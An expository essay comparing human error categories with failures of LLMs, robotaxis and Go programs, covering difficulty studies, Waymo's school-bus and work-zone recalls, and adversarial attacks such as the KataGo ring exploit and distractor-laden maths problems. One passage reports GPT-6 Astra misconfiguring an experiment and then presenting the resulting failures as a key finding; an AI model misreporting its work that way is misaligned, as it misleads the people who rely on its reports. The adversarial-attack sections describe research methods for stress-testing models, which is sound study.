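In almost every model and task, accuracy fell as items became harder for humans. This contradicts the claim that LLM errors are spread evenly, since people could roughly guess where these models would fail. But the models also failed on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level on any task, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items and hardly at all on easy ones. GPT-4 on science questions came closest to having a reliable range, with almost perfect accuracy up to medium difficulty.

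Zhou and colleagues' results on avoidance support Schneier and Sanders. Early models often produced output that didn't answer the question. Later models replaced much of this with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, as a person who knew their own limits would. People who checked the outputs often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers reduced avoidance by penalising hedged answers. If so, different training could reverse the change.

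These findings are now out of date because the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as current models commonly do. A model that can run a calculator, for example, can work out a sum instead of guessing it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how hard exam questions were for LLMs and for students who had already answered them. They treated 21 LLMs, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of candidates and estimated how hard each question was for the class. They then correlated the difficulty rankings for machines and for people. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. In the table below, "hard" and "easy" refer to the third of the questions that was hardest for people and the third that was easiest.

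| Exam | Questions | Correlation with human difficulty | Hard questions that over 90% of models solved | Easy questions that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are weak, partly because the models did so well. About three-quarters of the medical questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, so there was little difference in difficulty to rank.

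The last column is the best evidence in favour of human exams. If machines often failed at things people find easy, most of the models should have got some of the same easy questions wrong, but this hardly ever happened. However, the column counts only questions that more than half of the 21 models got wrong, so it would leave out a question that eight of them got wrong. The questions also came from exams written for people. Examiners have no reason to test medical students on something every medical student can do, so these exams may leave out the questions that would reveal a machine's oddest failures.

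Li and colleagues also had each model rate how difficult the questions would be for students, with the correct answer in view. They then checked whether a model gave higher ratings to questions it had itself failed. The average score was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5 scored highest at 0.67. Li and colleagues describe this as a lack of introspection, but they asked the models about students' difficulties, not about confidence in their own answers. The result shows only that a model's ratings of difficulty for students are a poor guide to its own errors.

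A better model can be a worse judge of what people find hard. GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with human difficulty, compared with 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found something similar on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 gave the best predictions and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. An examiner who asks a strong model to write questions at a given level will probably get some that are too hard.

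LLMs can imitate human errors if someone tells them which errors to make. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. When eight model configurations were asked only to predict a typical student's answers, the correlation between simulated and real pass rates ranged from −0.09 to 0.75. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different patterns of answers in 536 attempts, while the students produced 267. When the researchers also described each simulated student's skills, for example that the student could not borrow from a whole number, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 patterns, and another model's correlation rose from −0.06 to 0.77. These human-like errors came from a human analysis of students' mistakes that the researchers had put into the prompt.

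Without such a description, the simulated people are far too capable. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) gave one LLM 1,300 profiles matched to the Korean adult population and asked whether each person could do various tasks on a computer or phone without help. The model chose "not at all" in 0.2% to 0.3% of its answers, while 6,245 real adults chose it in 14% to 22% of theirs. Among people over 60 with at most a primary education, 86% of the real adults said they could not do any of the computer tasks, compared with 0% of the simulated ones.

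### Shared biases and confabulation

Other evidence suggests a closer resemblance. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and LLMs may confidently answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in comparing LLM errors with psychiatric symptoms. It also compares the effects of leading questions. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other, and an LLM is more likely to give a false answer when the question assumes a falsehood, such as that vaccines cause autism. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites research on another shared bias, the content effect, in which an argument's subject matter influences judgments of its logic. For example, people tend to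 accept an invalid argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion.

De Boer and colleagues mainly compare machine errors to confabulation, in which a person fills a gap in memory with an invented story and believes it. Confabulation is most common in conditions with severe memory loss, such as dementia. An LLM that lacks information may likewise produce a detailed and plausible falsehood, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. In both cases the invention fits its context, and the wording of the question affects it.

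Human and LLM confabulation resemble each other in behaviour, but de Boer and colleagues describe their mechanisms as fundamentally different. Human confabulation involves a breakdown in the processes that check where a memory came from and whether it is plausible. An LLM has no memories of past events and generates its answer from statistical patterns learned in training. De Boer and colleagues argue from existing research and report no new experiment, so their article does not measure how often people and LLMs would confabulate on the same questions.

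Confabulation also shows that tests designed for people can omit an error that people are known to make. Psychiatrists have long known about it, but bar examiners have no need to screen for it because few candidates have severe memory loss. To test an LLM for confabulation, which is common in LLMs, an examiner would have to draw on a clinical catalogue of errors.

### Benchmark scores and real work

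If machine errors closely resembled human errors, one might expect a model that tops the benchmarks to work as well as a highly qualified person. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested current models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the group's standards for its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

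*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders of that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of benchmark results (Mantell and Stewart). The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgment. The November round included newer models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

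The comparison is limited because the tasks are few and come from a single organisation, and because the index combines many benchmarks and so is not a pure example of a human-derived test. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the results omit one of the models' successes. Even so, models that led the index produced work that Epoch would not have accepted from an employee.

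Some AI failures resemble human errors. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Human researchers also mistake equipment faults for discoveries, an error that Reason would class as a mistake rather than a slip. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information, as an inexperienced designer might.

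### Which human categories transfer

Mistakes are the category of human error that applies best to LLMs. LLMs misread situations, apply familiar patterns where they don't fit and lack necessary knowledge, and they generally do so more often on questions that people also find hard. Items that check for confusable rules or false assumptions are therefore worth keeping in a test for machines.

The categories of slips and lapses partly apply to AI systems. When an LLM answers "America" to a question about a more obscure place, the error looks much like what Norman called a capture error, in which a habitual action displaces the intended one. Losing facts from the middle of a long document resembles a lapse. But the triggers differ: a flight instructor interrupts a checklist to provoke a lapse, while someone testing an LLM would do better to lengthen the document and move the important fact around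 in it.

The bodily causes of error in HFACS, such as fatigue, drunkenness and lack of oxygen, do not apply to AI models. Rotating a model off a task, as casinos do with dealers, would therefore achieve nothing. Models can also be checked in ways that people would not tolerate, such as by asking the same question many times in slightly different words. Supervisors rely on people to admit ignorance, which helps to find the gaps that a test missed, but the LLMs that Zhou and colleagues studied rarely admitted it.

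Other failures do not obviously fit any of the human catalogues. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". The same models get the answer right when the sum is written as "3913 + 92 =".

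## A worked case: robotaxis and the categories of driver error

Driving has a long-established catalogue of human error, and robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, now cover millions of miles a week in American cities. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Alphabet, because its competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### Five kinds of driver error

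Before robotaxis were common, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimated how many crashes would remain if automated cars made the same mistakes as people. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used more than 5,000 crashes from a federal survey of serious accidents. In each crash, at least one vehicle was towed away and emergency medical services came to the scene. The team read the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five categories. The examples below come from the IIHS summary, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

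| Category | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction; blocked view; noticing a hazard too late | 23% (with no other kind of error) |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed; wrong assumptions about what someone will do | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions; aggressive driving; following too closely | 41% |
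| Execution and performance | Wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre; overcorrection | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol or drugs; medical problems; falling asleep | 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one crash can involve several errors.

Mueller and colleagues assumed that automated cars would see better than people and could not be drunk or asleep. Such cars would prevent crashes caused by perception errors alone (23%) or involving an incapacitated driver (10%), about a third of the total. The other two-thirds might still happen if designers let the cars take the same risks as people, for example by speeding when a passenger is in a hurry. Even the one-third figure depends on every vehicle on the road being automated, the sensors working perfectly and nothing malfunctioning.

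The categories of driver error can describe a machine's failure too. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the system at first struggled to identify her (an error of perception), then did not predict that she would cross (prediction), and finally failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre (execution).

But the calculation starts from crashes that people had and subtracts some of them, so it cannot include crashes that only a machine would have. Mueller and colleagues did not set out to look for such crashes.

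### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on too early.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traces the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus. The car would then drive on to clear the way, even though the bus was still displaying its signals.

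The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next, and it then sometimes treated a waiting car as in the way when it was not. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo rolled out the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. In October its engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars had it by 17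 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board decided to issue a formal recall. The board's information included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It said the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passings, according to The Robot Report, including one while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Topka (2025), a NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off, as the district had requested. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according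 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Would a test of driver errors have found the fault?

Suppose an examiner had used the five categories to write a driving test for the August release. To test perception, the examiner might have shown the car a school bus in heavy rain, in low sun or half hidden by a truck. This would probably not have exposed the fault, because the cars concerned had recognised the bus and were stopped or stopping when the fault took effect. Tests of execution, such as emergency braking or swerving around an obstacle, would also have missed it, because the cars had no trouble carrying out the manoeuvre the software had chosen. The incapacitation category would have given the examiner nothing relevant to test.

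Prediction error is the category closest to the technical cause. But people who make prediction errors misjudge a gap or assume that another driver will give way. An examiner looking for those errors would have tested merging, crossing traffic and perhaps a child running out from behind the bus. The examiner would have had little reason to check whether the car wrongly treated itself as an obstacle to a stationary bus.

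Planning is the category most likely to have exposed the fault. It includes illegal manoeuvres, and people do pass school buses illegally, so a thorough examiner would have included a stopped bus. The result would have depended on when the test ended. An examiner thinking of an impatient driver might have given the car a pass as soon as it stopped. But Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, so an examiner who followed the law closely would have watched until the stop arm folded back. Even then, one run might have missed the fault, because it appeared only in certain circumstances.

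The date of the test would also have mattered. A car that passed in July could have failed in September with the same sensors, because a software release can change how a robotaxi drives overnight. People's driving habits change slowly enough for a licence to last for years, but a robotaxi's developer has to repeat the test with every release.

In Reason's terms the fault was a mistake, since the car did what the software had planned and the plan was wrong. Finding a human category for the fault is therefore easy after the event. The category would have helped the examiner beforehand only if it had also suggested the right scene to test. Thinking about speeding and tailgating would not lead an examiner to test a car that is driving considerately towards a bus.

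### Incidents after the fix

Five of the 19 passings in Austin took place after Waymo had assured the school district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes another case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

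The remote assistant's wrong answer was a human error, and a careful test of remote staff might have revealed a tendency to make such errors. But a catalogue of driver errors has no entry for a driver who stops correctly and then drives on because someone in another state has misread the scene. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. It also gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin had already reported its 19 by 24 November 2025, so these totals do not show how many came later. Waymo says it has received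 no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA is trying to establish what caused the later incidents, since the cause may not be the fault that appeared in August 2025.

NHTSA is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries.

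### Freeway work zones and flooded roads

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

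Waymo gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A test of human perception errors could well have exposed the Phoenix failures, because missing a sign is an ordinary driver error. An error in ranking hazards would have been harder to find, because the examiner would have had to combine a work zone with another hazard that pushed the car towards it.

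Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway service on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The update helps the cars recognise work zones better, gives work zones more priority over other hazards and makes a car slow down when it may be in one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar but smaller incident in April, in which an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. As with the school buses, the car had detected the hazard and begun to respond correctly, so a test that only checked detection would have passed it.

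### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash far less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The advantage varies widely by type of crash, as these figures for injury crashes show.

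| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo computed these figures itself. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of robotaxi operators, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

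Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such correction and show reductions at least as large. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

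IIHS made its own comparison using a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind 13 times, and the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice. This probably explains much of the weak front-to-rear figure in the table, since a robotaxi has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

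The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for the mileage, and the judgments about reporting are subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These factors are unlikely to fully explain a difference as large as the one both studies found.

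Waymo has therefore reduced crashes by much more than the one-third that Mueller and colleagues expected from better perception and sobriety alone. The comparison is rough, because their estimate covered more serious crashes and assumed roads without human drivers. But it suggests that Waymo also removed many planning errors, such as speeding, and that the catalogue of driver errors was a good guide to what a safer car should avoid.

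### How the crash rate can fall while new failures appear

A system can have fewer crashes than people of every type that people have, and still fail in ways that they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance. A robotaxi fleet avoids 90 of these but has eight of a kind that people never have. Its total is 18, which is 82% fewer than the human drivers would have, but no test built from human crashes would cover eight of the 18, or 44%.

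Nobody has measured this share for Waymo, and the crash statistics are poorly suited to measuring it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Waymo's figures, sorts crashes into 11 groups taken from databases of human crashes. A crash with a new cause would go into whichever group it physically resembled. For example, if a car stopped for no reason and another vehicle hit it from behind, the crash would count as front-to-rear.

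The recalled faults hardly show up in these figures. The August 2025 fault caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash rate. The work-zone incidents took place on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. The statistics also don't count cars that block a road without causing a crash, as robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco and a stoppage in Wuhan.

Waymo's overall rate also combines many software releases. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release that ran for 10 million miles would have about seven on average. If a fault raised that to nine, nobody could tell the increase from chance. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the data by release would weaken the statistics, and says it evaluates each release separately before deployment.

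For someone deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, the total number of crashes matters more than how unusual the failures are. A fleet with 18 crashes is better than drivers with 100, even if some of the 18 are strange. The total is much less useful for deciding whether to certify the next release, because it describes earlier software. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

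### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a higher standard for self-driving vehicles than the average driver meets. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to authorise. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A vehicle must also be able to drive legally, which the Act defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That condition would cover passing a school bus illegally, even if nobody was hurt.

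According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving, where it is the standard for judging drivers. The government based its draft principles on the behaviour of such drivers. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups this behaviour under five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and responding to hazards, following the rules of the road, interacting with other road users, and adjusting to road conditions. These themes largely match the categories Mueller and colleagues used, except that they leave out incapacitation.

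The choice of human benchmark matters in practice. On the Austin street in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, so the Waymo car would have looked ordinary compared with the drivers around it. A careful and competent driver would have waited. The careful and competent driver is therefore a good standard for judging a failure that someone has already seen, including one no human driver would have. It helps an examiner less in finding the failure, because a list of what good drivers do doesn't show which combination of software features will make a car stop doing it.

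The British principles are not yet final. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). In the American cases, NHTSA acted through crash reports, investigations and recalls once the cars were on the road.

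## Small changes to the input that break a model but not a person

Ordinary traffic exposed the faults in Waymo's cars. Other failures rarely occur in ordinary use and appear only when someone looks for an input that causes them. An adversarial input is one chosen or altered to make a system fail. In the classic demonstrations, researchers change the pixels in a photograph of an animal by amounts too small for people to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the animal now names a different one.

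### How an attacker finds the input

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a score that rises as the network's answers get worse. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

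where f is the network, L is the loss and ε is the largest permitted change to any one pixel value. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value and shift all of them in the harmful direction at once. An attacker without the weights can try many changes and keep the ones that work.

A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes to a picture can reverse a model's answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results to get the log-odds that the picture shows a cat rather than a dog. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, the sum falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. That is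 enough to change the output from a 95% probability of a cat to a 95% probability of a dog.

If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out and would typically have shifted the sum by only about 0.015. A tester who adds random noise to pictures would therefore conclude that this classifier is very stable. Real networks often respond almost linearly to very small changes, although they are not linear.

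Any change to a word or a Go move is visible, so attacks on language models and game programs need other limits. For example, the attacker may add only sentences that leave the right answer unchanged, or play only legal moves.

### Why human catalogues have no such category

Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance. The alterations had added faint patterns that carried real information about cats, and the first classifier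 had been using them.

A catalogue of human error could hardly include failures of this kind, because its compilers start from something a person did wrong, and a change that people cannot perceive does not alter what they do. HFACS has a category for perceptual errors, but it covers illusions that pilots experience in flight, which nobody designed to fool a particular pilot.

Examiners would also tend to drop one of two questions that differ only by an irrelevant clause, because the questions look like duplicates and the time for each candidate is limited.

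### The attack on KataGo

The board game Go is an unusually clear case, because the best programs play far better than people yet lose to moves that an amateur could answer. Players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

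Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It claimed one corner, left stray stones elsewhere and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo then scored nothing for territory that still contained the stray stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead, so the adversary arguably exploited a loophole in the scoring. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all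 of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary, which exploited a weakness unrelated to passing. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped only partly. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

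For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An examiner who ranked KataGo, professionals, amateurs and the adversary by playing strength would have had no reason to expect this. People had been using KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

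### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, adapted the adversary's method after studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work against the programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

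David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He noted that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. He suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties again. This shortcut would be right in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would do little to replace it. Wu was over 70% confident in this general explanation.

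### Defences and the position in 2026

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against KataGo networks that had practised on ring positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

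| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

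The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

The attacks took less computing power than the defences. The newly trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% of what had gone into training its opponent. The defended program had learned to beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but it lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. People see these variations as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against.

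The vision transformer lost to ring attacks too. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that the cause may be the game itself or self-play. A program that only plays opponents like itself may seldom encounter a large ring, and when it does, its opponent misjudges the ring in the same way.

The weakness appears to have survived into 2026, although the recent evidence is thin. In August the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs nine handicap stones, but he did not present a test (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview by Go Magic, still includes circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with. KataGo moved to a transformer design in mid-2026, and AI Sensei, a company that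 sells Go analysis, says the change reduced misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published win rates for newly trained adversaries against these networks.

In a widely reported match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. That handicap is worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and in the second game Shin protected it by simplifying the opening and won by 4.5 points. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin received two stones and won narrowly by playing well, whereas Pelrine gave nine stones and won by exploiting the ring.

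### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so this case is not conclusive evidence about how LLMs behave. LLMs can fail after much simpler changes to the input that nobody has optimised to make them fail.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated maths problems with a controlled number of distractors. A typical problem gives the number of supermarkets on one campus and how other numbers depend on it, then asks for one of them. The distractors are sentences of the same form about shops irrelevant to the question. Yang and colleagues added one to 15 distractors to problems that took two to five steps to solve, and gave six models 100 problems per condition.

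A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so an examiner who checked only the answers would have underestimated the problem. Checking answers against the key likewise missed faulty reasoning on the legal questions that Mishra and colleagues used.

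Yang and colleagues also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The larger exponent does not fit the step accuracies, because it implies that 15 distractors should nearly quadruple the error rate, which rose from 57% to 81%. Accuracy clearly declines as distractors are added, but the formula is not a reliable way to predict by how much.

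Training models on problems with many distractors helped them resist distractors, including on problems unlike those they were trained on. The six models are also old now, and none of these results shows how a current frontier model would do.

### Irrelevant prompts that steer the answer

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that are unrelated to a task but still change how a model performs it. One LLM wrote 24 candidate prompts, for example about a persona or a ritual, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The researchers kept the five prompts that worked best, had the LLM write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on questions not used in the search.

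They tested four open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With a different irrelevant prompt for each benchmark, the largest model averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68.0% for a program that tailors prompts to the task. The irrelevant prompts did not improve the smallest model's results over a plain request to think step by step.

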